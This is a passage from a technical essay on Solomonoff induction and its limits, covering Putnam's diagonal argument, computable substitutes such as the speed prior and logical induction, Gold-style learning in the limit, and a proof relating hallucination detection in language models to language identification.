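where |*p*| is the length of *p* in bits. The sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to a shorter one. *M*(*x*) is the probability that the machine prints *x* first if someone feeds it coin tosses instead of a program. After the symbols *x*, the forecast for a 1 is *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*), where *x*1 is *x* followed by a 1.

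### The completeness theorem

Suppose a source generates bits at random, with probabilities that a program of *k* bits can calculate. At each step, let *p* be the source's probability for a 1 and *m* the mixture's forecast. Solomonoff proved that the expected total of (*m* − *p*)² over any number of steps is at most about (*k* ln 2)/2, or roughly 0.35*k*. The proof extends the argument about the alternating sequence.

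1. The source is one of the predictors in the mixture, with a weight of about 2^(−*k*). The mixture therefore gives any data at least 2^(−*k*) times the probability that the source gives them.
2. Divide the source's probability for the data by the mixture's, and take the natural logarithm. By step 1, the result is never more than about *k* ln 2.
3. The expected value of this logarithm is a sum with one term for each prediction, and each term is at least 2(*m* − *p*)². The expected total of 2(*m* − *p*)² is therefore at most about *k* ln 2, and dividing by two gives the theorem.

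For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, the bound on the total squared error is about 35. Over 10,000 predictions, the squared error averages at most 0.0035, or a typical gap of about six percentage points between the forecast and the true probability. Over a million predictions, the gap falls to about 0.6 points. Since the total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero, so the universal mixture is a complete predictor.

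The theorem compares the mixture with someone who knows the source but still can't foresee a coin toss. Leike and Hutter report a related result for forecasters who must name the next symbol instead of giving a probability. If someone who knows the source makes *E* mistakes on average, Solomonoff's method makes at most *E* plus some multiple of √*E* plus a constant.

The bound doesn't specify when the errors occur. A source that prints a million zeros and then switches to ones has a short description, but just before the switch the mixture will assign a high probability to another zero. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff considered a system that answers algebra questions until its errors are small, and then receives linguistics questions. We should expect large errors after the change. They don't contradict the theorem, because a source that answers both kinds of question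 has a longer description, and so a larger *k*, than one that answers only algebra questions. A good record therefore doesn't guarantee that the next forecast will be accurate unless the user knows something about *k*.

### The diagonal argument against computable predictors

No computable predictor can be complete. Let *R* be any program that takes the symbols so far, always finishes, and outputs the probability that the next symbol is 1 as a fraction. We can use *R* to build a sequence on which *R* fails.

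1. Run *R* on the symbols so far, starting with none.
2. If *R*'s probability for a 1 is less than one half, write a 1. Otherwise write a 0.
3. Go back to step 1.

*R* always assigns the actual next symbol a probability of at most one half, so its error is at least one half at every step. But the sequence is computable, because the three steps are a program that generates it. A complete predictor's errors would shrink towards zero on this sequence, so *R* is not complete.

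The sequence can be very simple. The mixture of three predictors first gives a 1 a probability of 0.44, so the construction writes a 1, which eliminates the alternating predictor. The other two never give a 1 a probability below one half, so neither does the mixture, and every later symbol is a 0. The resulting sequence is 1000000... Adding a predictor that always predicts zeros would correct the mixture's predictions for this sequence, but the construction would then produce a different one.

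Under Laplace's rule, a standard formula in statistics, if *a* of the first *n* symbols were ones, the probability that the next is a 1 is (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The sequence that defeats this rule is 010101 and so on. The rule does not use the order of the symbols, so it works well for biased coins but misses the alternating pattern here.

Hilary Putnam published the diagonal argument in 1963 as an objection to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define a *degree of confirmation*, a number for how strongly some evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam wanted such a definition to be computable and to eventually recognise any computable pattern, as he thought scientists could. He proved that no definition meets both conditions. In a radio lecture, he concluded that there can be no "cleverest possible" learning machine (quoted in Sterkenburg, *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility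 of a Universal Learning Machine*).

One of Putnam's examples was a row of objects in which the prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He would consider only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of the observations immediately before it. This avoids the contradiction by giving up completeness, since a method restricted to such laws would not recognise the prime pattern however long it continued.

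Putnam believed that scientists could avoid this limit by keeping a list of the hypotheses that people propose and always predicting with the first one that fits the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, this method eventually settles on it. But Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and others, objects that this only moves the difficulty to the list. No program can list rules for all the computable sequences if every rule must always give an answer, because a diagonal argument could then use the list to construct a computable sequence that is missing from it. A list that covers every computable pattern must therefore come from something that no computer can imitate, and a mixture of predictors would do equally well with the same list.

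Solomonoff noted in 1964 that a mixture of all computable predictors is not computable, and he gave a version of the diagonal argument in his 2009 chapter. He considered this incomputability desirable because no computable method could offer the same guarantee.

### Semi-computable mixtures

A program can't list all and only the predictors that always answer, but it can list all programs, including those that stop answering at some point. Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin made this idea rigorous around 1970. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) examines whether it avoids Putnam's argument.

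Once the mixture includes programs that may stop producing output, its probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. The remainder is the probability that no further symbol comes. Such an assignment of probabilities is called a *semi-measure*. It is *semi-computable* if a computer can approach each probability from below, through estimates that never decrease. The universal mixture *M* is semi-computable because a computer can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−|*p*|) to its estimate of *M*(*x*) whenever a program *p* has printed *x*.

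The class of semi-computable semi-measures has a universal member, *M*. For each other member of the class, *M* gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability which that member gives it. The class of computable predictors has no universal member. Putnam's construction doesn't apply directly to *M* because it requires choosing the less likely next symbol, and there is no way to tell whether an estimate below one half will rise later.

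A forecast, however, is the ratio *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*), and a ratio can fall even when both of its parts rise. Suppose *M*(*x*1) is first estimated at 0.2 and *M*(*x*) at 0.4, which gives a forecast of 0.5. If the estimates rise to 0.21 and 0.6, the forecast drops to 0.35. If the estimate of *M*(*x*1) then rises to 0.4, the forecast climbs to 0.67. The forecasts are limit-computable because both estimates converge, but Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that they are not semi-computable. Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof using a sequence made of runs of ones.

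1. Suppose that a computer could approach the forecasts from below. An endless run of ones is a computable sequence, so a complete predictor must at some point give the next 1 a probability above one half.
2. Search for such a point by improving the estimates for runs of every length side by side. As soon as one estimate passes one half, the true forecast must be above one half too, because the estimates never decrease. Write that many ones, and then a 0.
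3. The sequence that continues from there with ones for ever is also computable, so the same search will succeed again. Write the new run of ones, then another 0, and repeat.

The resulting sequence is computable. But at each of its infinitely many zeros, the predictor assigned a probability above one half to a 1, so its errors don't shrink towards zero. This contradicts the completeness theorem, so the supposition in step 1 must be false. The proof fails for forecasts that are only limit-computable, because an estimate that has passed one half may later fall back below it.

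Leike and Hutter also examined two ways of correcting for the missing probability. The table lists their results for both and for the original mixture.

| Version of the mixture | Probabilities of sequences | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| All programs | semi-computable | limit-computable, but not semi-computable |
| All programs, rescaled at each step so that the forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to one | limit-computable, but not semi-computable | limit-computable, but not semi-computable |
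| Only programs that print for ever | not limit-computable | not limit-computable |

The proof of the last row covers particular universal machines, not all of them. That row's version is harder to compute because excluding the programs that stop printing requires knowing whether a program prints infinitely many symbols, and that question is not limit-computable. Solomonoff's theorem, with the constant (*k* ln 2)/2, is about the second version.

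Leike and Hutter describe a program for limit-computable forecasts as an "anytime algorithm", because a user can stop it at any moment and get a preliminary answer. Sterkenburg points out that this leaves anyone who needs a forecast today with a dilemma about when to stop. If a computable rule decides, the rule and the estimates together form a computable predictor, which Putnam's argument shows to be incomplete. If no computable rule decides, the forecaster isn't following a procedure. Solomonoff thought good approximations were enough in practice.

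### Stronger machines and random answers

The diagonal argument also shows that no limit-computable predictor succeeds on every limit-computable sequence. A computer with an *oracle*, a device that correctly answers any question about whether a program halts, can calculate exactly what an ordinary computer can reach in the limit. It can therefore work out the forecasts of any limit-computable predictor and write down the less likely symbol each time. The resulting sequence is limit-computable, and the predictor fails on it.

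Therefore, no limit-computable predictor is reliable on every limit-computable sequence. A stronger oracle makes more predictors available, but also more sequences, and Sterkenburg shows that the same problem arises at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Solomonoff's mixture is still a complete predictor, because completeness requires success only on computable patterns, but it is not the best of the predictors that are equally hard to compute.

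Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that the obstruction recurs with any oracle whose answers are fixed. A *reflective oracle* avoids it by sometimes answering at random. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will print a 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite. A fixed "yes" or "no" would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the program prints a 1 with probability exactly one half, and a reflective oracle may give either answer when the probability equals the threshold.

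A reflective oracle makes possible a class of predictors that contains its own universal member, and a machine with the oracle can compute that member's forecasts. An ordinary computer can't calculate the oracle's probabilities, because it could then calculate the forecasts too, which Putnam's argument rules out. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a computer can approximate their probabilities, but again its estimates may still change.

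### When the source is not computable

The completeness theorem assumes that a program can calculate the source's probabilities. This assumption allows for chance, since a fair coin is a computable source even though no program can predict its tosses. But it excludes some conceivable worlds, and Sterkenburg observes that it is hard to evaluate the claim that nature produces only computable sources. The theorem therefore does not answer Hume's question about what justifies expectations. It replaces the assumption that the future will resemble the past with the much broader one that some program describes how the data arise.

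A weaker guarantee holds without any assumption about the source. A forecast's *log loss* is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred, so a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and one quarter gives two. On every sequence, computable or not, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most about *k* bits, where *k* is now the complexity of that predictor. If a 100-bit weather program has a total loss of 4,000 bits over 10,000 days, the mixture's total loss is at most about 4,100 bits.

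Sterkenburg compares this with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, that it will succeed if any method can. The comparison would be more convincing if people could use the mixture, but it is not computable, unlike the predictors the guarantee measures it against.

A sequence can also be partly computable. Suppose every second symbol repeats the one before it, while the others follow no computable rule. A person would soon notice the repetition and predict half the symbols perfectly. Kusum reports a proof by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane that the original version of Solomonoff's mixture can fail to learn this repetition, although the rescaled version learns every such partial pattern. Kusum extended the positive result to predictors with reflective oracles, including cases where the rule gives only upper and lower limits for a probability.

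### The choice of universal machine

Every complexity, and therefore every starting weight, depends on the choice of universal machine or programming language. The invariance theorem limits the difference between two languages to the length of a translator between them, which can be long. If a source takes 100 bits to describe in one language and 1,100 in another, the bound on the total squared error rises from about 35 to about 381. Over 10,000 predictions, the bound on the average squared error is 0.038 instead of 0.0035. Both mixtures still converge to the right probabilities if the source is computable.

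Nothing limits how much the choice of language can matter for a fixed amount of data. For any sequence, someone can design a language in which one short command prints it, and the mixture will then give that sequence a high probability from the start. Sterkenburg notes that the probabilities two universal mixtures give to the same sequence can differ by an arbitrarily large factor.

Solomonoff at first considered the dependence on the choice of machine a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine. When he thought he had found one, he realised that he had no use for it, because choosing the machine lets a forecaster put in what they already know. He compared two doctors, one who diagnoses strictly by the book and one who also draws on experience with patients. The first might be easier to defend in court, but Solomonoff would rather be treated by the second.

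This is a good reason to use prior knowledge, but it means that the mathematics alone does not determine what to expect. The theorem also does not establish that simple explanations are more likely to be true. The proof needs only that every computable source has some positive weight, and Sterkenburg points out that many different ways of assigning the weights produce the same class of universal mixtures. A forecaster who favours short programs is making an assumption about the world, as Chisholm's methodist does in choosing a rule for sorting banknotes.

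## Computable substitutes and what each gives up

Solomonoff's universal mixture is incomputable, so a forecaster has to use a computable substitute. Solomonoff thought the forecaster lost very little by this and called the incomputability "of a very benign kind". A forecaster with limited time can search for the models with the greatest total weight and average those. More searching brings the average closer to the exact mixture. The forecaster can never know how close it is, but Solomonoff argued that people rarely need to know. They need an estimate of their future errors, and they can get one by *cross-validation*, which means choosing models with part of the data and measuring how well they predict the rest.

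Comparing models is also easy. Solomonoff scored each model by adding its length in bits to its log loss on the data, where lower is better. A 100-bit model with a log loss of 9,000 bits scores 9,100. A 600-bit model with a log loss of 8,200 bits scores 8,800, so it gets more weight despite its length.

Cross-validation can't detect a change that comes after the data it tests. If a source prints a million zeros and then switches to ones, any test on the first million symbols will put the error close to zero. Solomonoff's completeness theorem doesn't share this weakness, because it covers even this source.

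Sterkenburg's objection about stopping applies here too, because a search with a computable stopping rule is a computable predictor and so can't be complete. Solomonoff accepted this, so the dispute is mostly about what people want from a predictor. People who want good forecasts of ordinary data can use an approximation and test it, but no program they can run comes with a guarantee for every computable pattern.

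### Approximations need not agree

Critics of Solomonoff induction object that its forecasts depend on the choice of universal machine and that they are incomputable. Defenders answer the first objection by noting that, with probability one, mixtures built on different machines come to agree as data accumulate. They answer the second by pointing to computable approximations. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argued that the two answers are incompatible, because computable approximations need not come to agree.

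Two universal mixtures agree eventually because each gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. Anything with positive probability under one therefore has positive probability under the other, and David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed in 1962 that this is enough. Computable predictors are not guaranteed to agree, because each gives probability zero to the sequence that Putnam's construction builds against it, and another computable predictor may give that sequence a positive probability.

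Neth's example uses one predictor that always gives a 1 a probability of one half and another that gives probability one to an endless run of zeros. Even after a million zeros, the first gives the next zero a probability of one half and gives probability zero to the claim that every later symbol will be a zero. The second gives that claim probability one, and more zeros never reduce this disagreement.

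Neither of these is a serious approximation to the universal mixture, and Neth claimed only that agreement isn't guaranteed. One could accept only approximations that agree about what is impossible. But then they would all rule out the same computable sequences in advance, and Solomonoff's method was attractive because it ruled out none.

Another defence is that the approximations are only tools for estimating a person's real probabilities, which are those of the mixture. Neth doubted that any physical agent could have probabilities that no computation produces. The defence is stronger than this objection suggests for someone who keeps refining estimates of one mixture, because those estimates converge for any given data. It doesn't help two people who have chosen different machines and need forecasts by a deadline.

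### Why a powerful predictor must be long

A more modest aim is a computable predictor that learns every pattern up to some level of complexity. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) works out how long such a predictor must be. Legg's predictors output a single next symbol instead of a probability, and they learn a sequence if they make only finitely many mistakes on it. He allowed them unlimited time and data.

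Legg proved that a predictor needs a complexity of at least about *n* bits to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* bits.

1. Let *p* be such a predictor. Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which *p* is wrong about every symbol.
2. *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, so this one must have a complexity above *n*.
3. A program for the sequence needs only the shortest program for *p* and some fixed instructions, say *c* bits, for reversing each prediction. The sequence's complexity is therefore at most that of *p* plus *c*.
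4. It follows that the complexity of *p* is greater than *n* − *c*.

If *c* is 100, a predictor that learns everything up to a million bits must be longer than 999,900 bits.

A predictor of roughly this length exists. Let *h* be the number of programs of up to *n* bits that print for ever. There are fewer than 2^(*n*+1) such programs, so writing *h* takes about *n* bits, and the predictor has *h* built in. After seeing *k* symbols, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel until *h* of them have printed *k* + 1 symbols. It then copies the next symbol from the first of these that matches the data. Once *k* is large enough, only the programs that print for ever reach *k* + 1 symbols, and any that generate a different sequence no longer match the data.

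Like the table of answers to ten hard questions, this predictor exists, but nobody has a general way to find it. If a program could calculate *h* from *n*, that program plus the rest of the predictor would be far shorter than *n* bits for large *n*, which the first half of the theorem rules out.

Short predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. "Always predict zero" learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, even if a million random symbols come first, but it fails on 1111..., one of the simplest sequences.

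Legg's second theorem sets a limit *m* for every sound theory with listable axioms. For any *n* above *m*, the theory can't prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to *n*. To see why, suppose we write a program that searches the theory's proofs for such a result and outputs the predictor it finds. The program has a fixed length apart from the digits of *n*, and a million takes only 20 bits to write. If the search succeeded, a program much shorter than *n* bits would output a predictor whose complexity must be about *n*. This is impossible for large *n*, so no such proof exists.

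Legg estimated that *m* is on the order of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, for reasonable choices of theory and machine. He concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. That goes further than the theorem, which covers only proofs that a predictor learns every sequence up to a given complexity. Mathematicians can still prove that a predictor learns a large class of sequences defined in some other way.

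### Limiting the running time

Legg gave one such proof himself, for sequences that don't take too long to compute. After seeing *n* symbols, his predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps and copies the first one that matches the data. It learns every sequence that some program can generate while taking fewer than 2^*n* steps to reach the *n*th symbol. The predictor is short, so the sequences that only long predictors can learn must all be extraordinarily slow to compute. The predictor is impractical, though, because after 100 symbols it would need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps.

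In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *speed prior*, which averages over programs as Solomonoff did but also penalises slow ones. Doubling the number of steps a program needs to print the data roughly halves its weight. The calculation runs in phases, and phase *i* adds at most 2^(−*i*) to the probability of any sequence. Someone who stops after phase 30 therefore knows that the remaining phases would add less than a billionth in total, a guarantee that Solomonoff's mixture doesn't provide.

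If a program of *k* bits prints the data in *t* steps, the speed prior's total log loss is at most about 2*k* + log₂ *t*. For a 100-bit program that takes a trillion steps to print a million symbols, the bound is about 240 bits, or 0.00024 bits per symbol. But if a 100-bit program takes 2^*n* steps to print *n* symbols, the bound is 200 + *n* bits, which is worse than the *n* bits lost by always forecasting one half. The bound therefore guarantees good forecasts for patterns that are quick to compute, but not for very slow ones. Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2016 that the speed prior predicts every deterministic sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*). They also proved that calculating the speed prior itself takes longer than polynomial time.

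### Probabilities for mathematical sentences

A procedure that can't decide whether Goldbach's conjecture is true might still give it a sensible probability. In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir set out conditions for assigning probabilities to sentences in a language that includes arithmetic.

1. Every truth of arithmetic has probability one.
2. If two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.
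3. The probability that some number has a property is the limit, as *n* grows, of the probability that one of the numbers from 0 to *n* has it.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that arithmetic can't define any assignment that meets these conditions, so no program can compute one. Such an assignment gives false sentences of arithmetic probability zero, so defining it in arithmetic would also define which sentences of arithmetic are true, which Tarski proved impossible.

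Mercier and colleagues found that relaxing the first condition, which builds in knowledge of every arithmetical truth, isn't enough. Suppose the condition requires probability one only for the theorems of Peano arithmetic. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, Peano arithmetic can prove that each particular even number above 2 is not a counterexample. The probability of a counterexample among the first *n* numbers is then zero for every *n*. By the third condition, the probability that there is any counterexample is also zero, so the conjecture gets probability one even if nobody can prove it. The same reasoning, applied to one quantifier after another, gives every true sentence probability one and every false sentence probability zero.

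Gaifman and Snir knew about the difficulty, so they required only that the probabilities of simple observations, such as "the fiftieth swan is white", be definable in arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues object that these sentences contain no arithmetic apart from numerals, so the restriction defeats the purpose of a rich language.

Their own proposal drops the third condition and bases the other two on what Peano arithmetic can prove. Some assignments that meet these weaker conditions are limit-computable. One construction goes through all sentences in order and accepts each one unless Peano arithmetic, together with the sentences already accepted, refutes it, in which case it accepts the negation. Accepted sentences get probability one and the rest get zero. Averaging several such assignments, each starting from different observations, produces probabilities in between.

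No assignment that meets even the weaker conditions is computable. If one were, a program could go through the sentences in order and add either each sentence or its negation, keeping the joint probability of all its choices positive. At least one of the two options always qualifies, and the program can find one by computing both probabilities more and more precisely until one is clearly above zero. The program would produce a consistent, complete theory that extends Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

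Mercier and colleagues consider a limit-computable probability useless in practice, because at any moment the estimate may be far too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results about the long run, but they usually know how fast their estimates improve as the sample grows.

### Logical induction

One option is to let a reasoner not know some consequences of what it already accepts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a program that gives every sentence a probability and revises it each day as a slow theorem prover releases new theorems.

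"Logical Induction" treats each probability as a price. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.3 means anyone can buy or sell a share for 30 cents. A trader is a program that reads the prices and places orders in polynomial time. It *exploits* the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay below a fixed amount. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no trader can exploit.

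Many sentences will never be proved or refuted, so the market can't wait for a proof before valuing shares. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would measure the chance that a sentence is provable. Logical induction instead values a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems released so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

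The program that sets the prices works as follows.

1. List all polynomial-time traders. Make a copy of each with a budget of $1, another with $2 and so on, and scale down each copy's orders so that it can't lose more than its budget.
2. Combine all the copies into one large trader, with weight 2^(−*k*−*b*) for the copy of trader *k* that has a budget of *b* dollars. The large trader can lose at most $2. If any single trader could exploit the market, the large one could too, because it includes a fixed share of that trader's orders.
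3. On day *n*, search for prices at which the large trader's orders can gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars, however the sentences turn out. Suitable prices always exist because orders must change continuously with the prices. A trader who buys below 60 cents and sells above it, for instance, must place no order at exactly 60 cents.

The large trader's total gains stay below $1 because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never exceeds 1. It therefore can't exploit the market, and neither can any of the traders that make it up.

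This implies that the price of every sentence converges, since a trader could otherwise keep buying low and selling high. It also implies that, in the limit, theorems are priced at $1, refuted sentences at zero, and all other sentences strictly in between. The limiting prices also predict sequences at least as well as Solomonoff's mixture, up to a constant.

A theorem's price can also rise before its proof is found. If a polynomial-time program writes out an endless list of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1, even if its proof won't appear for centuries. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. Where no efficient pattern exists, prices settle on frequencies, so if no trader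 can predict the digits of π, a claim that some distant digit is a 7 will cost about 10 cents.

Self-reference causes less trouble for a procedure that prices sentences than for a checker that must answer yes or no. Consider the sentence "On day *n*, this sentence will cost less than 50 cents." If it costs noticeably less, it is true and traders profit by buying it, and if it costs more, it is false and they profit by selling. As *n* grows, its price on day *n* therefore approaches 50 cents.

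Suppose the theorem prover works from ZF, and that ZF is sound. ZF then can't settle whether the 215-state machine from the busy beaver problem halts. The probability assigned to "the machine halts within a billion steps" goes to zero, as it does for any other fixed number of steps. But the probability of "the machine halts" does not go to zero, because ZF can't refute that sentence. This violates Gaifman and Snir's third condition, which every limit-computable assignment must violate for some sentence.

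Logical induction doesn't guarantee how soon its prices become accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can take a sentence and a margin of error and return a day after which the sentence, if provable, will always be priced within that margin of $1. Such a function would let us decide whether any given sentence is provable. We would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a margin and a day after its deadline on which the price was still too low. If the sentence isn't provable, its price converges to something below $1, so the second search succeeds once the margin is small enough. One of the searches would always finish, which is impossible because provability is undecidable.

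Someone who sees a conjecture priced at 97 cents today therefore can't calculate how far that is from its final price. The designers call the algorithm "ultimately impractical".

### Hypotheses that a formal method leaves out

Suppose an alien brings a device and claims that it correctly answers every question in some formal language. After testing it for a while, a person might begin to suspect that the claim is true. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (Wei Dai, 2012) argues that a formal method of induction can't do the same if it expresses its hypotheses in that language. By Tarski's theorem, the method can't state that the device is always right, so it gives the claim probability zero, and no amount of evidence can raise that.

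Logical induction also gives probability zero to the device answering every question in arithmetic correctly, if we add symbols for the device's answers to its language. The limiting prices are limit-computable, and a limit-computable assignment can give positive probability to an infinite sequence of answers only if that sequence is limit-computable, which the sequence of correct answers is not.

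A commenter on Dai's post replied that Solomonoff's mixture could still learn to use a device that answers halting questions. The rule "if the device reports that a program runs forever, expect it never to stop" is computable, so the mixture includes it and would come to rely on it. This is a good answer for forecasting, which only requires predicting what people will observe. No finite set of observations could show that the device is always right. Dai, however, wanted a method that could also believe the device is always right, or else a principled reason to give such devices probability zero.

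Another commenter thought it unfair to blame induction, because Tarski's theorem applies to any language in which someone tries to talk about all truths, including those stated in that language. Dai agreed that the problem is wider than Solomonoff induction. People may have it too. They can say "this device is always right" only in a language richer than the one the device answers questions about. A formal method could also use that richer language, but the same problem would then arise with a more powerful device.

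### Ordinary statistical learners

Most forecasting software avoids these difficulties by considering only a limited set of rules. Context tree weighting, a method from the 1990s that engineers use to compress data, averages over rules that look back only a fixed number of symbols, the kind Carnap was willing to consider. The method is fast and has well-understood error bounds, but it would never learn Putnam's prime-number pattern.

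Statisticians who make narrower assumptions can often say how large an error to expect. If 10,000 draws are independent and the source doesn't change, the share of ones in the sample will be within one percentage point of the true probability about 95% of the time. This calculation requires no knowledge of Kolmogorov complexity.

| Method | Computable? | What it can learn | Usable error bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
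| Universal mixture | No, its forecasts are only limit-computable | Every computable pattern | No, because the bound depends on the source's complexity, which no procedure can compute |
| Time-bounded priors, such as the speed prior | Yes, but very slow | Patterns that some program can compute quickly enough | Partly: users can calculate forecasts to any accuracy, but the bound on losses depends on an unknown program's length and running time |
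| Logical induction | Yes for each day's prices, no for their limits | Patterns among provable and refutable sentences that a polynomial-time program can find, and every computable pattern in the limit | No, because no computable function bounds how long the prices take to become accurate |
| Ordinary statistical learners | Yes, and often fast | Patterns in a class chosen beforehand | Yes, if the data meet the method's assumptions |

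## Proofs about detectors that learn from examples

Developers of automated fact-checkers usually give a program examples and let it find a rule that separates true statements from false ones. Since the 1960s, mathematicians have studied what can be learned from examples. More recently, computer scientists have applied this work to *hallucinations*, which are fluent but false statements by a language model.

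### What a stream of data can settle

In their 1965 papers, Gold and Putnam considered computers that revise an answer while a calculation continues. An investigator can likewise revise a conclusion as data come in. Kevin Kelly's book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996) classifies hypotheses by the kind of success that a method of investigation can guarantee. Suppose an investigator checks once a day, forever, whether a website is working.

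| Hypothesis | What a method can guarantee |
|---|---|
| The site will fail at least once | Verify it: the first failure proves it, but if the site never fails, no disproof ever comes |
| The site will never fail | Refute it: the first failure disproves it, but no proof ever comes |
| The site will fail exactly once | Settle it in the limit: answer "no", change to "yes" at the first failure and back to "no" at the second |
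| The site will fail only finitely many times | None of these |

No method settles the last hypothesis, because an opponent who controls the website can make the method change its answer for ever. The opponent keeps the site working until the method outputs "yes, only finitely many failures". This must happen eventually, because otherwise the site would work for ever and the method would miss a true hypothesis. The opponent then makes the site fail every day until the method outputs "no", which must also happen eventually, and repeats both steps without end.

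A method can still meet a weaker standard. If the method answers "yes" on each day the site works and "no" on each day the site fails, it settles on "yes" exactly when the hypothesis is true. When the hypothesis is false, the method may never settle on an answer.

The opponent's strategy works against any method, computable or not, because the data up to any given day fit both answers. A faster computer or an oracle for the halting problem would therefore not help.

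### Identifying the truth from true examples

In 1967 Gold applied this idea to learning a language from correct sentences. A learner has a list of candidate sets, one of which is the true set. It receives members of the true set one at a time, possibly with repeats, and every member eventually appears. The learner names a candidate after each example. It *identifies the true set in the limit* if, from some point on, it always names the right one.

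Suppose the candidate sets are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The learner can name the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the examples so far. After 12 and 18, for instance, it names the multiples of 6. If the true set is the even numbers, the greatest common divisor reaches 2 by the time the number 2 appears, and then stays there.

Gold also gave a list of sets on which every learner fails. It contains {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all positive whole numbers. An opponent shows the number 1 over and over until the learner names {1}, then shows 2 until it names {1, 2}, then 3, and so on. The learner must eventually name each of these sets, or it would fail when that set is the true one. But the whole stream contains every positive whole number, so the learner fails because it keeps naming finite sets and never settles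 on the infinite one.

Without the infinite set, the task is easy, because the learner can always name the smallest candidate that contains all the examples. The infinite set creates a problem because true examples can never show that a guess is too large.

Dana Angluin found the exact condition for success in 1980. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) states it using *tell-tales*. A tell-tale of a candidate is a finite set of its members that are not all contained in any smaller candidate inside it. A learner can identify every candidate on a list exactly when each has a tell-tale. For the multiples of 6, the number 6 alone is enough, since any candidate that contains 6 contains all its multiples. On Gold's list, the set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers is contained in one of the finite candidates.

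### Detecting hallucinations from true statements alone

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar game for a program that checks a language model.

1. There is a list of candidate sets of statements. Each candidate represents one way the world might be, and contains the statements that would then be true.
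2. An opponent picks one candidate, *K*, as the truth. The opponent also picks any set of statements, *G*, to represent everything the model can output.
3. At each step, the opponent reveals one statement from *K*. Every statement in *K* must eventually appear.
4. At each step, the detector asks whether particular statements are in *G*, as many as it likes so long as the number is finite. It then answers whether the model hallucinates, meaning that *G* contains something outside *K*.

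A detector succeeds if all its answers are correct from some step on. Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can succeed on a list of candidates exactly when a learner can identify those candidates from true examples.

One half of the proof turns a learner into a detector. At step *t*, the detector gives the learner the examples so far, and the learner outputs a candidate. The detector then goes through the first *t* statements in a fixed ordering of all statements and reports a hallucination if the model asserts any statement outside the candidate.

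Suppose the truth is the even numbers and the examples begin 12, 24, 36, 48, 2. After four examples, the learner's hypothesis is the multiples of 12. If the model outputs the multiples of 4, the detector wrongly reports a hallucination because 4 isn't a multiple of 12. The fifth example corrects the learner, and the detector permanently withdraws the report. If the model outputs the multiples of 3, the detector reports a hallucination at the third step because the model outputs 3, and it never withdraws the report because 3 isn't even.

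In general, the learner eventually settles on *K*. If the model asserts anything false, the detector eventually reaches it in the ordering. Karbasi and colleagues are mistaken in presenting the multiples as a case with no detector, because the greatest common divisor identifies the truth and a detector then follows from their own proof.

The other half of the proof turns a detector into a learner. At step *t*, the learner takes the first *t* candidates and keeps those that contain every example. It runs a separate copy of the detector on each of these, treating the candidate as a model's output, and names the first one for which the detector reports no hallucination.

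Only finitely many candidates come before *K* on the list. If one lacks a truth, the learner drops it when that truth appears. If one contains every truth and also something false, the detector eventually reports a hallucination. *K* passes both tests from some step on, so the learner settles on it.

Detection is therefore impossible on Gold's list. Suppose the model asserts every whole number. It hallucinates if the truth is one of the finite sets but not if the truth is all the whole numbers. The opponent keeps showing 1 until the detector reports a hallucination, then 2 until it reports another, and so on. The stream contains every whole number, so the model never hallucinates, yet the detector reports hallucinations infinitely often.

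Many richer lists have the same problem. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, point out that identification fails even for the regular languages, the sets of strings that a program with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

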